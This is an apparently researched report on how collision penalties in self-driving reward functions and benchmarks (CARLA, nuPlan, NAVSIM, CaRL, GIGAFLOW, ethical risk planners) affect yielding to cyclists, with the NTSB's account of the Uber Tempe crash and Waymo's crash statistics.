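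CIRL varies its collision penalty only by whether the car hits a road user or an object. It subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian and 50 for hitting anything else, such as a tree or pole. It also subtracts 100 points for every tenth of a second that the car overlaps the pavement or the oncoming lane. A car that swerved into an empty oncoming lane for one second to avoid a pedestrian would lose 1,000 points, ten times the penalty for hitting the pedestrian.

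### What benchmarks charge for a collision

Benchmarks also put a price on collisions, and researchers have an incentive to design rewards that produce high scores. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the current rules for the simulator's public ranking, multiply the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor:

penalty factor = 1 / (1 + sum of (coefficient × number of infractions))

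The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting another vehicle, 0.6 for hitting a static object and 0.4 for running a red light. Under the previous rules, CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each collision multiplied the score by a fixed factor. The table shows how much of its score a car keeps if it completes the route.

| Collisions | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
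|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian | 50% | 50% |
| One vehicle | 60% | 58.8% |
| One static object | 65% | 62.5% |
| Two pedestrians | 25% | 33.3% |

Under the current rules, the penalty is 50 points for hitting a pedestrian and 41 for hitting a vehicle, a ratio of only 1.2. The rules set no separate penalty for hitting a cyclist, so if the software counts cyclists as vehicles, the penalty is the same 41 points. The penalty also shrinks with each collision, to 17 points for the second pedestrian and 8 for the third.

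Slow driving can lower a car's score more than a collision does. The rules add up to 0.4 to the penalty sum for each quarter of the route that the car drives too slowly relative to nearby traffic. A car that gets the maximum penalty in all four quarters but hits nobody keeps 38% of its score, less than a car that keeps up with traffic and hits a pedestrian.

Some CARLA scenes can block the car indefinitely. Waiting out the four-minute limit adds 0.4 to the penalty total, which reduces a perfect score to 71. If the car instead forces its way through, with probability p of hitting a pedestrian, its expected score is 100 − 50p. Waiting therefore scores higher only when p exceeds 57%, or 69% if the obstacle is a vehicle.

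The nuPlan benchmark is stricter. According to Jaeger and colleagues, a collision that is the car's fault reduces its score for the scene to zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average in which progress counts for 5 parts out of 16. If waiting for a cyclist halves the car's progress and everything else is perfect, the score is 84 out of 100. The yield threshold, the collision probability above which waiting scores better, is then about 16%, whether the car might hit a cyclist or another car.

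NAVSIM, a related benchmark that also uses recorded drives, scores an at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle as zero. One collision with a static object, such as a traffic cone, halves the score. NAVSIM does not count being hit from behind as the car's fault, whereas CARLA does. Tuning a car for NAVSIM therefore does less to discourage hard braking in front of a motorcyclist than tuning it for CARLA.

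### Collision costs since the audit

Driving policies have improved considerably since 2021, and CaRL shows that they can do so without a large collision penalty. Its reward function gives 1 point for each percent of the route completed. A collision with anything ends the drive and subtracts 1 point, the same as running a red light. A drive that crashes halfway therefore earns 49 points, while staying parked earns 0, so CaRL would have failed the test that Knox and colleagues used, as seven others did. The designers kept the penalty small so that, early in training, the car would not lose points by starting to drive.

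CaRL nevertheless scored 64 on the CARLA benchmark, compared with 22 for Roach with its original training settings. Its vehicle collision rate was 0.36 against Roach's 2.42, and its pedestrian collision rate was 0.01 against 0.45. Jaeger and colleagues designed the reward so that a drive with no infractions earns the most. When the car can complete its route without a crash, even a small penalty for crashing favours the crash-free drive.

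The size of the penalty matters when the car has to weigh a small risk against a delay. CaRL's reward has no term for time, but training gives each reward 1% less weight for every tenth of a second it lies in the future. At 16.4 km/h on a 1 km training route, driving on is worth about 4.6 points after this discount. If the car first waits ten seconds, that falls to 1.7. A collision loses the 4.6 points and 1 more. Leaving aside a separate penalty for close passes, the yield threshold is:

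(4.6 − 1.7) / 5.6 ≈ 52%

With these numbers, a car facing a ten-second wait should turn unless a collision is more likely than not, whether it would hit a cyclist, a lorry or a lamp post.

Because a collision is penalized mainly through the loss of reward for the rest of the trip, the penalty also shrinks as the car nears its destination. Jaeger and colleagues encountered this problem in nuPlan, where scenes last 15 seconds and a car can finish its route early. Their policies drove aggressively and did less to avoid collisions. They fixed this with a bonus for every moment without a crash, worth up to 60 of the 100 available points. A parked car now earns 60 points and one that crashes halfway through the scene earns about 50, so this version passes the audit's first test. Its indifference point is still very lenient, since driving scores higher than parking if just over one drive in five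 succeeds.

The Tartu group's 2026 policies also have a low collision penalty. GIGAFLOW, another self-play system, varies the penalty during training, as the Tartu group did. But Jaeger and colleagues point out that someone still has to find good values before the car can drive.

Other researchers try to avoid a single exchange rate between safety and speed. In *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) calculate one policy update that would improve efficiency and another that would improve safety, then combine them in a way that reduces the conflict between the two. In simulated multi-lane traffic, the resulting policy drove efficiently and almost never violated its safety constraints.

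## Does changing the costs change what the car does?

In simulations, cars running the same driving program braked, steered and gave way differently in the same scenes when researchers changed the collision costs. But most of these experiments changed several things at once, and none of those described here varied only the cost ratio between cyclists and cars.

### How large an effect to expect

The left turn gives an idea of what such an experiment would have to detect. Suppose again that the error in the other road user's predicted arrival time is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds. With the invented costs used earlier, the self-driving car turns in front of another car only if it will clear the crossing point at least 1.32 seconds before the other car's predicted arrival. The table shows the margin it needs to turn in front of a cyclist.

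| Cost ratio | Yield threshold for a cyclist | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 1.32 s |
| 1.5 | 0.033% | 1.36 s |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1.56 s |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 1.77 s |

A cost ratio of 10 adds about a quarter of a second, in which a cyclist at 20 km/h covers 1.3 metres. A ratio of 1.5 adds less than a twentieth of a second. The effect grows when predictions are less accurate, and with a standard deviation of one second, a ratio of 10 adds 0.6 seconds. The added time changes the outcome only in encounters whose margin falls within it, so an experiment with a few dozen scenes could easily miss the effect.

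### Uniform and injury-based penalties

In *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, Porav and Newman (2019) trained the same program with two different penalties. Their simulated car starts each scene between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds from a collision, at up to 30 m/s (108 km/h). It can brake and steer, but the other road users do nothing to avoid the crash.

Under the uniform penalty, the program loses 1 point for every pedestrian or car occupant involved in a crash. Under the injury-based penalty, it loses an amount that depends on how dangerous the crash is to each person:

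pedestrian: 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09 × v))

car occupant: (0.621 × Δv / 71)⁴

Here v is the impact speed and Δv is the delta-v, both in km/h. (The formulas come from studies of the risk of death, although Porav and Newman report their results as probabilities of severe injury.)

At a closing speed of 50 km/h, the injury-based penalty is 0.083 for a pedestrian and 0.0023 for someone in one of two equal cars, a ratio of 36. The ratio is about 50 at 30 km/h and 24 at 100 km/h. The uniform penalty has a ratio of 1 at every speed.

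The table compares the two programs with a car that only brakes in a straight line. It shows the probability of severe injury for three of the twelve combinations of speed and time to collision that Porav and Newman report.

| Time to collision and speed | Person at risk | Braking only | Uniform penalty | Injury-based penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s, 20 m/s | Pedestrian | 5.40% | 2.46% | 1.09% |
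| 0.5 s, 20 m/s | Car occupant | 0.37% | 0.47% | 0.001% |
| 0.5 s, 30 m/s | Pedestrian | 6.08% | 2.86% | 3.49% |
| 0.5 s, 30 m/s | Car occupant | 0.83% | 0.58% | 0.66% |
| 0.75 s, 20 m/s | Pedestrian | 0.36% | 0.19% | 0.17% |
| 0.75 s, 20 m/s | Car occupant | 0.60% | 0.75% | 0.12% |

The injury-based penalty did at least as well as the uniform one in every combination except 0.5 seconds and 30 m/s, where it did worse for both groups. With 1.5 seconds to spare, neither program injured anyone.

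The improvement more likely came from how the injury formulas treat speed than from the higher ratio. The formulas penalise a fast crash more than a slow one, whereas under the uniform penalty, slowing down before an unavoidable crash does not reduce the penalty. A higher ratio would be expected to protect pedestrians at the expense of car occupants, but the occupants were usually safer too. The experiment changed the ratio and the effect of speed together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

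It also has little to do with yielding. Neither reward penalizes lost time, so the car never has to trade off a small risk against a delay. And by the time these scenes begin, a car at a junction would already have started its turn.

### A 50% higher penalty for hitting a cyclist

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use different penalties for different road users. Their program earns 25 points for reaching its destination and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. They trained it in 1,300 simulated scenes based on traffic that Waymo recorded in six American cities, and tested it in 75 others.

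Under these penalties, driving can score higher than parking even when a crash is more likely than not. If we count only the points for arriving and crashing, and give a parked car 0, driving scores higher as long as the probability of hitting a vehicle is below 25/35, or 71%. For hitting a cyclist, the limit is 25/40, or 62.5%.

The rest of the reward further shrinks the difference between hitting a vehicle and hitting a cyclist. The car earns up to 0.7 points per step for driving at its desired speed. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, as it does in the simulator, a car that stands still for just over two seconds loses as many points as the penalty for hitting a cyclist. A car that crashes also loses its remaining reward, which is about 95 points when it is ten seconds from its destination, ignoring discounting and the smaller terms. At that point, it loses 105 points in total for hitting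 a vehicle and 110 for hitting a cyclist, so the effective ratio between the two penalties is 1.05 instead of 1.5.

In one test scene, the car was following a cyclist on a two-lane road with dense traffic in the opposite lane. The higher penalty for hitting a cyclist did not by itself make the car stay behind. The program trained with this reward alone steered to one side and immediately tried to overtake, leaving an uncomfortably small gap.

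Li and Okhrin kept the penalties at 10 and 15 in every version of the program, so the scene cannot show how a different ratio would have affected the car's behavior. They never trained a version with equal penalties or with a much larger penalty for cyclists.

### Limits on accumulated risk

Li and Okhrin varied a separate cost for risk, meaning collision probability times harm, which they estimated with Geisslinger and colleagues' formula. In "selfish" mode, the risk cost is the average risk to the self-driving car. In "ethical" mode, it is a weighted sum of the average risk to everyone, the differences between people's risks, and the greatest harm anyone could suffer.

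A simple way to use a risk cost is to multiply it by a fixed weight and subtract it from the reward. Li and Okhrin instead set a limit on how much of it the car may accumulate over a drive:

maximise the expected return, subject to: expected accumulated risk cost ≤ limit

To enforce the limit, the training program uses a multiplier, λ. The policy tries to maximise:

expected return − λ × (expected accumulated risk cost − limit)

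The program raises λ when the policy exceeds the limit, which increases the penalty for risk, and lowers λ, though never below zero, when the policy stays under the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.6 and the policy accumulates 0.9. When λ is 10, the excess of 0.3 subtracts 3 points from the policy's score, and driving faster may gain more than that. When λ has risen to 100, the same excess subtracts 30 points, and slowing down gives a better score. Training should settle at a value of λ that keeps the policy just within the limit.

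An engineer who uses this method sets a limit on average risk, and the training program calculates how much weight to give risk relative to speed. The formula for the risk cost still determines how much a cyclist's risk counts compared with a driver's. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can take a large risk in one scene if it takes very little in the others.

The risk cost is close to zero at most moments and occasionally jumps, so Li and Okhrin used prioritised replay, which trains the program more often on stored moments where its estimate of the future reward or risk cost was furthest off. Each update gives these moments less weight, to correct for choosing them more often. With the limit set at 1.0, only the complete program learned to stay within it. A version without prioritised replay and a version whose network had no memory of earlier moments both failed.

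The table shows the average risk in the test scenes. In the two rows marked "penalty", the program subtracted the risk cost from the reward without any limit.

| Risk cost in training | Limit | Risk to others | Risk to the self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard reward) | – | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Selfish, penalty | – | 0.164 | 0.040 |
| Ethical, penalty | – | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.119 | 0.025 |
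| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.031 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.157 | 0.044 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.031 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.029 |

Adding any risk cost made the biggest difference. At the strictest limit, a car that counted only its own risk (selfish mode) reduced the risk to others by 75%, because smoother and more careful driving protects both sides. Counting everyone's risk (ethical mode) reduced it by a further 28%. This further reduction is less certain, because the standard deviation in both modes was about 0.07, more than twice the difference between them. In the version without memory, the risk to others was higher in ethical mode (0.213) than in selfish mode (0.158).

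The complete program kept its distance behind the cyclist and did not overtake. The versions without memory or prioritised replay tried to overtake, although they had the same limit. Yielding therefore required successful training as well as a suitable cost function.

In another scene, the self-driving car had right of way and was driving beside a cyclist when another car turned into its road. With the standard program, the self-driving car hit the other car. With the complete program, it moved left to give the cyclist more room, then slowed down and let the other car in.

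Several features of the experiment make the results look better than they might be on a road. The tests measured risk with the same formula used to train the program to reduce it. Li and Okhrin started from the recorded paths of cyclists and pedestrians and added random errors to predict where they would go, but a real car would not have those paths in advance. They also list only one set of coefficients for the harm formula, while Geisslinger and colleagues fitted separate curves for people inside and outside vehicles. If the program used one curve for everyone, it estimated greater harm to cyclists only because they have less mass.

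Li and Okhrin suggest that engineers could better protect vulnerable road users by giving extra weight to their risk and harm. They did not test this, and gave everyone equal weight.

### Whose risk the planner counts

Switching from a selfish to a collective cost function also changes the cost ratio. In the left turn, a selfish cost function gives a ratio close to zero, because the cyclist poses almost no danger to the people in the self-driving car. With the illustrative injury curves used earlier, a collective cost function, which counts everyone's harm, raises the ratio to about 1.3.

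Geisslinger illustrates the choice with a car driving between a truck and a cyclist. Moving towards the cyclist increases the cyclist's risk, while moving towards the truck increases the car's own. A "selfish" planner, which counts only the car's own risk, would tend to keep away from the truck.

The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built combines five principles.

| Principle | What it does in the planner |
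|---|---|
| Overall risk | Adds the average risk to all road users |
| Equality | Adds the average difference in risk between pairs of road users |
| Greatest harm | Adds the worst harm that anyone could suffer, whatever its probability |
| Responsibility | Subtracts part of the risk to people who create the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules |
| Maximum acceptable risk | Rules out trajectories above a fixed risk unless no better one exists |

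The planner adds the resulting risk cost to costs for comfort and progress. If every available trajectory breaks one of the planner's basic requirements, it minimises only the risk cost. The planner rules out an overtaking manoeuvre that endangers a cyclist too much, as long as the car can stay behind.

The responsibility principle would favour cyclists, because it holds drivers partly responsible for the mass and speed they bring into traffic, even if they drive perfectly. If a driver's share of responsibility were 20%, the overall-risk term would count only 80% of that driver's risk, which would multiply the cost ratio by 1.25.

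Geisslinger and colleagues compared this ethical planner with a selfish one and with a standard one that ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenes from the United States, Europe and China. The other road users did not react to the self-driving car, so the team left out the responsibility principle. They weighted the remaining parts of the risk cost equally.

Most of the risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest values for each group. Both planners that considered risk exposed every group to less risk than the standard one did. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed other road users to much less, especially the vulnerable ones.

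The simulated crashes support this less clearly. Total harm to vulnerable road users was similar with the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, a summary from IEAI, the Munich institute that took part in the work, presents as the main result that cyclists face higher risks with the selfish planner. That is true of the risks the planner calculated, but the simulated crashes don't confirm it.

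### Less harm in total, more to vulnerable road users

In *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, Wei and Wang (2023) reran the planner in 2,000 scenes from the same collection and compared it with their own version. Their version adds a cost for trajectories whose total risk is above a reference value and improves the network that predicts where other road users will go.

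| | Original planner | Wei and Wang's version |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes completed | 70.7% | 78.0% |
| Total harm | 22.35 | 18.16 |
| Harm to the self-driving car's occupants | 11.50 | 9.86 |
| Harm to all other road users | 10.84 | 8.30 |
| Of which vulnerable road users | 3.11 | 3.45 |

Total harm fell by 19%, but harm to vulnerable road users rose by 11%, so their share of the total rose from 14% to 19%. Wei and Wang suggest that the new cost may have had too much weight, because it is based on total harm and not on who suffers it.

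The increase may also be due to chance. The harm values are probabilities of serious injury, so a total of 3.11 means about three expected serious injuries in 2,000 scenes. The increase of 0.34 is about a third of one injury, which a single crash could account for. Even if the increase is real, the new prediction network could have caused it instead of the new cost, because Wei and Wang changed both at the same time.

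### When the principles conflict

In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the original planner. According to the summary by Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, the criticism is that some of the planner's principles are taken out of context and can directly oppose each other.

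Equality can conflict with reducing overall risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the planner can choose between two trajectories with the same maximum possible harm.

| | Risk to the self-driving car | Risk to the cyclist | Average | Difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory A | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Trajectory B | 0.35% | 0.35% | 0.35% | 0% | 0.35% |

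With equal weights, the planner chooses trajectory B, although it is more dangerous for both. Philosophers call the argument that equality can favour such outcomes the levelling-down objection. A higher weight on average risk would reverse the planner's choice.

The greatest-harm principle raises a different problem because it ignores probability. Suppose the car has a 0.02% chance of hitting a cyclist and the harm would be 0.1, so the cyclist's risk is 0.00002. The planner reduces the influence of the greatest harm by raising it to a power of at least 1. With a power of 2, the term is 0.01, which is 500 times the cyclist's risk, and it would still be 0.01 if the collision were ten times less likely. Equal weights therefore don't give the principles equal influence, and a car that yields may be responding mostly to how bad a crash could be rather than how likely it is. Li and Okhrin's ethical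 mode contains the same term, so this may also explain part of its caution.

Tolksdorf and colleagues add the criticism that the planner treats risk as if it were the same from both sides. This is fair about uncertainty, because another driver may be less sure than the self-driving car about what the car will do. It is less fair about harm, because the formula calculates separate values for the cyclist and the people in the car.

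### The car that waited when it counted other people's risk

Tolksdorf and colleagues tested a selfish and a collective cost function with less else changing between them. Their planner balances risk against staying on its intended path and at its intended speed, with smaller costs for crossing lane markings and abrupt control. They compared three versions of the risk cost:

- egoistic: the risk to the self-driving car
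- altruistic: the risk to other road users
- collective: the average of the egoistic and altruistic costs

The weight on risk was the same in all three. The collective cost is an average, not a sum, so counting more people doesn't by itself make the car more cautious.

At a T-junction, the self-driving car had to turn left across other traffic. It turned before another vehicle reached the junction when it used the egoistic cost function, but stopped and let that vehicle pass when it used the collective or altruistic one. The scene, predictions and planner were the same, so changing the cost function changed who went first in this scene.

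The full test used 683 scenes, of which 547 were at T-junctions, 71 involved merging and 65 came from recordings of an American highway. On average, switching from the egoistic to the collective cost reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%, depending on how predictable the self-driving car was to them. It increased the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%.

The collective cost reduced the car's progress only slightly. At the T-junctions, the car covered an average of 52.3 metres with the egoistic cost and between 51.7 and 52.0 metres with the collective one. With the altruistic cost, it covered as little as 46.4 metres. The altruistic cost also put the car at much higher risk, without consistently making others much safer than the collective cost did.

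Counting other people's risk doesn't always make the car yield. In one merging scene with the collective cost, the team varied only how uncertain the other drivers were about what the self-driving car would do. The car accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles when the drivers were fairly sure, but slowed down and merged behind both when they were less sure.

This experiment shows that whose risk the planner counts can decide whether it yields. It is weaker evidence about cyclists, because the test examples that Tolksdorf and colleagues describe involve only vehicles, and most of the difference between the two sides comes from uncertainty. They measured severity by kinetic energy and adjusted the calculation in a way that made severity differ less between the two sides. They also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models that could estimate it are still at an early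 stage.

The other vehicles in the simulation did not react to the self-driving car. In real traffic, a driver might brake for a car that turns in front, which would make a collision less likely. The planner might then turn first more often, even with the collective cost.

### One policy with adjustable costs

Two separately trained policies can drive differently even with the same reward, which makes them harder to compare. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid this problem. GIGAFLOW, the system they developed at Apple, trains a single neural network to control every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulated town, with up to 150 of them at once.

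Like the Tartu group's policies, the network takes randomly varied reward weights as an input. Each road user has its own weights, including those for avoiding collisions, stopping at red lights and reaching its goal, and the network receives only the weights of the road user it is controlling. In 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, it learns to act under many combinations of weights. Some of the resulting drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic.

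After training, researchers can change a single weight and rerun the same scene with the same network. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reduced the weight for red lights, the car became more likely to run them to achieve its other goals. Since nothing else about the driver had changed, this is direct evidence that a cost can affect a decision.

They also ran a long test with weights that put safety first for every road user. The cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, compared with about 829,000 kilometres between police-reported crashes for American drivers. The weights can explain only part of this difference, because the team also reduced the random disturbances to the cars' movements and let the network act more often in this test. Every car also met only other cautious drivers controlled by the same network.

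Later systems have used the same method. Sisask and colleagues confirmed that changing the weights produced the intended range of driving styles. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* describes a system that varies the weights during training, then fixes them at a "careful-driver" setting when the car drives.

The effect of a reward can also depend on who else is on the road. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares planners trained by self-play with two rewards. The simpler reward covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, and the more complex one added terms such as comfort and lane position. The researchers tested both planners among copies of the trained policy and among cars that followed simple rules. Both had trouble adapting to the rule-following cars, and the gap in performance between the two kinds of traffic was larger with the more complex reward.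 *CounterPlay* (2026) notes that self-play can also produce driving conventions that are incompatible with human behaviour. A policy might therefore learn when to yield to copies of itself but misjudge when to yield to a human cyclist.

GIGAFLOW's method would suit a test of the cost ratio, but the reward that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe has a single incentive for avoiding collisions, whatever the car hits. Researchers would need to add separate weights for cyclists and cars, and give the network the type of approaching road user as an input. They could then repeat the left turn at cost ratios of 1, 10 and 100, varying the cyclist's arrival in steps of a twentieth of a second, and record the margin at which the car switches from waiting to turning.

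## What have cars on public roads shown?

Researchers can change one cost in a simulator and rerun the same scene, but outsiders can't do that with a company's commercial car. They have to rely on crash investigations, crash rates and accounts of how the cars drive. One of the most detailed investigations covers the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a test car operated by Uber killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

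### How the Uber car misread a woman with a bicycle

The car was travelling at about 44 mph at night with an operator in the driver's seat. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did next in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
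|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continues along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and continuing along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continues along the next lane |
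| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The software used the label to predict where the object was going. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. It also used the object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the label changed. So although the sensors tracked the woman across the road for several seconds, the software repeatedly lost the record of her sideways movement. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had labelled the person a pedestrian continuously, and it never gave her that label.

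A high cost for hitting a cyclist would have made no difference. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software labeled the object "bicycle" but predicted that it would stay in the next lane. The collision probability was effectively zero, so the expected cost would have been too, however high the cost of hitting a cyclist was set.

Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was about 48 metres away when it first labelled the woman a bicycle, so a correct prediction then could have prevented the crash. By the time it predicted a collision, it was about 20 metres away.

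The software then suppressed braking for one second, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, no collision cost could have made the car brake. When the second ended, the car still could not avoid the crash within its limits, and its design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the impact speed, so it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

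The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changes, treat crossing mid-block as a possible goal, and brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the same scene, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The technical changes that the NTSB describes do not include a higher collision cost.

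### Waymo's injury crashes by type of road user

Waymo is the only robotaxi company in the United States that publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can calculate crash rates only for Waymo. The safety data on Waymo's website cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas, up to June 2026. The table compares its injury crashes with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas.

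| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The intervals come from a Poisson calculation, which allows for chance in Waymo's counts but not for errors in the human estimate. All the counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

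Waymo's peer-reviewed research found similar reductions over a shorter distance. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). Injury crash rates with cyclists, pedestrians and motorcyclists were also significantly lower.

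The smaller reduction for cyclists than for vehicles at intersections does not mean that Waymo assigns a lower cost to hitting a cyclist. The cyclist row covers every kind of crash with a cyclist, including those that yielding could not prevent. The rates are also per mile, so they would be lower if Waymo's routes had fewer cyclists.

An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found a smaller overall reduction. It counted crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The interval around that reduction is roughly 59% to 75%, accounting only for chance variation in the 64 crashes.

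The result varied by city. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. These figures come from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), where the three researchers work.

Waymo's own data show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two results differ partly because the IIHS study includes crashes that only damaged property. Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the expected number of cyclist crashes would fall from 65 to about 44, and Waymo's reduction in those crashes would fall from 86% to 80%.

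### Is the average driver the right comparison?

Some critics accept that Waymo is safer than the average driver but consider that standard too low, as in Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). The human average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone. Waymo says it cannot easily calculate a crash rate for unimpaired drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

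A rough calculation suggests that drunk drivers alone do not explain the gap for cyclists. Drunk drivers are involved in 14% of fatal American cyclist crashes. If the same share applied to injury crashes, and sober drivers covered nearly all the miles, removing drunk drivers would lower the expected number of cyclist crashes from 65 to 56. Waymo's reduction would still be 84%. Removing distracted drivers too would shrink that reduction further, but by an unknown amount.

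Injury comparisons also favor robotaxis because a car on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared crashes that caused at least a visible injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Someone was injured in 66% of the human crashes and 28% of the driverless ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had a passenger. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the difference. Waymo points out that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82%, about as much as injury crashes, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Empty cars also have little effect on comparisons of injuries to cyclists and pedestrians, who are outside the car.

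Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped. The crash rates may not apply elsewhere.

### Left turns and rear-end crashes

Jang also compared the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have, which requires no mileage data. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, as in the left turn, made up a smaller share of driverless crashes, 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on how Jang decided which crashes police would have recorded. If that range holds for Waymo, combining it with the 68% lower crash rate implies 85% to 93% fewer such crashes per mile.

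A language model sorted the crash reports into types, and Jang could not check its accuracy for these turns. Counting every driverless crash that involved a left turn or U-turn gives an upper limit for these turns' share of driverless crashes. That limit was below the human share in most comparisons, but above it after Jang reweighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which driverless cars operate. By contrast, a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which Jang also discusses, found that automated vehicles were about twice as likely as human drivers to crash when turning. That study included driver-assistance systems and matched crashes by conditions, so the two results are hard to compare.

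Even if the difference is real, caution at the junction is only one possible explanation. Route-planning software that avoids difficult left turns would also reduce these crashes, without changing how the car makes such turns when it has to.

Waiting might be expected to do harm through rear-end crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes (88 of about 183). In Denver, police reported that a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo that had stopped or slowed for a pedestrian. They cited the driver for following too closely, according to Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*.

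Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos were hit from behind 40% less often than cars with human drivers, and ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often. If yielding more readily causes some rear-end crashes, Waymo appears to prevent more than it causes, perhaps by braking earlier and more gently.

### Injured cyclists and a child

In July 2026, a cyclist was seriously injured in a crash involving a Waymo in Miami Beach. According to Waymo's account to NHTSA, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, the Waymo had stopped to yield to a pedestrian when another car pulled out from the opposite kerb. That car began a U-turn and struck the cyclist, whose bicycle slid into the front of the stationary Waymo. If the account is correct, a higher cost for hitting cyclists would not have prevented the crash.

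A San Francisco cyclist sued over where a Waymo stopped. According to *Waymo advierte a los ciclistas que esperar que los robotaxis respeten*, a post on the Spanish news aggregator Menéame, the car stopped in a bike lane and a passenger opened the rear door into her, throwing her against a second Waymo that was also blocking the lane. A cost function could account for this risk only if it included what passengers might do after the car stops.

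In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The company says the car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating. Their findings may show whether the car should have been driving more slowly where a child could be hidden.

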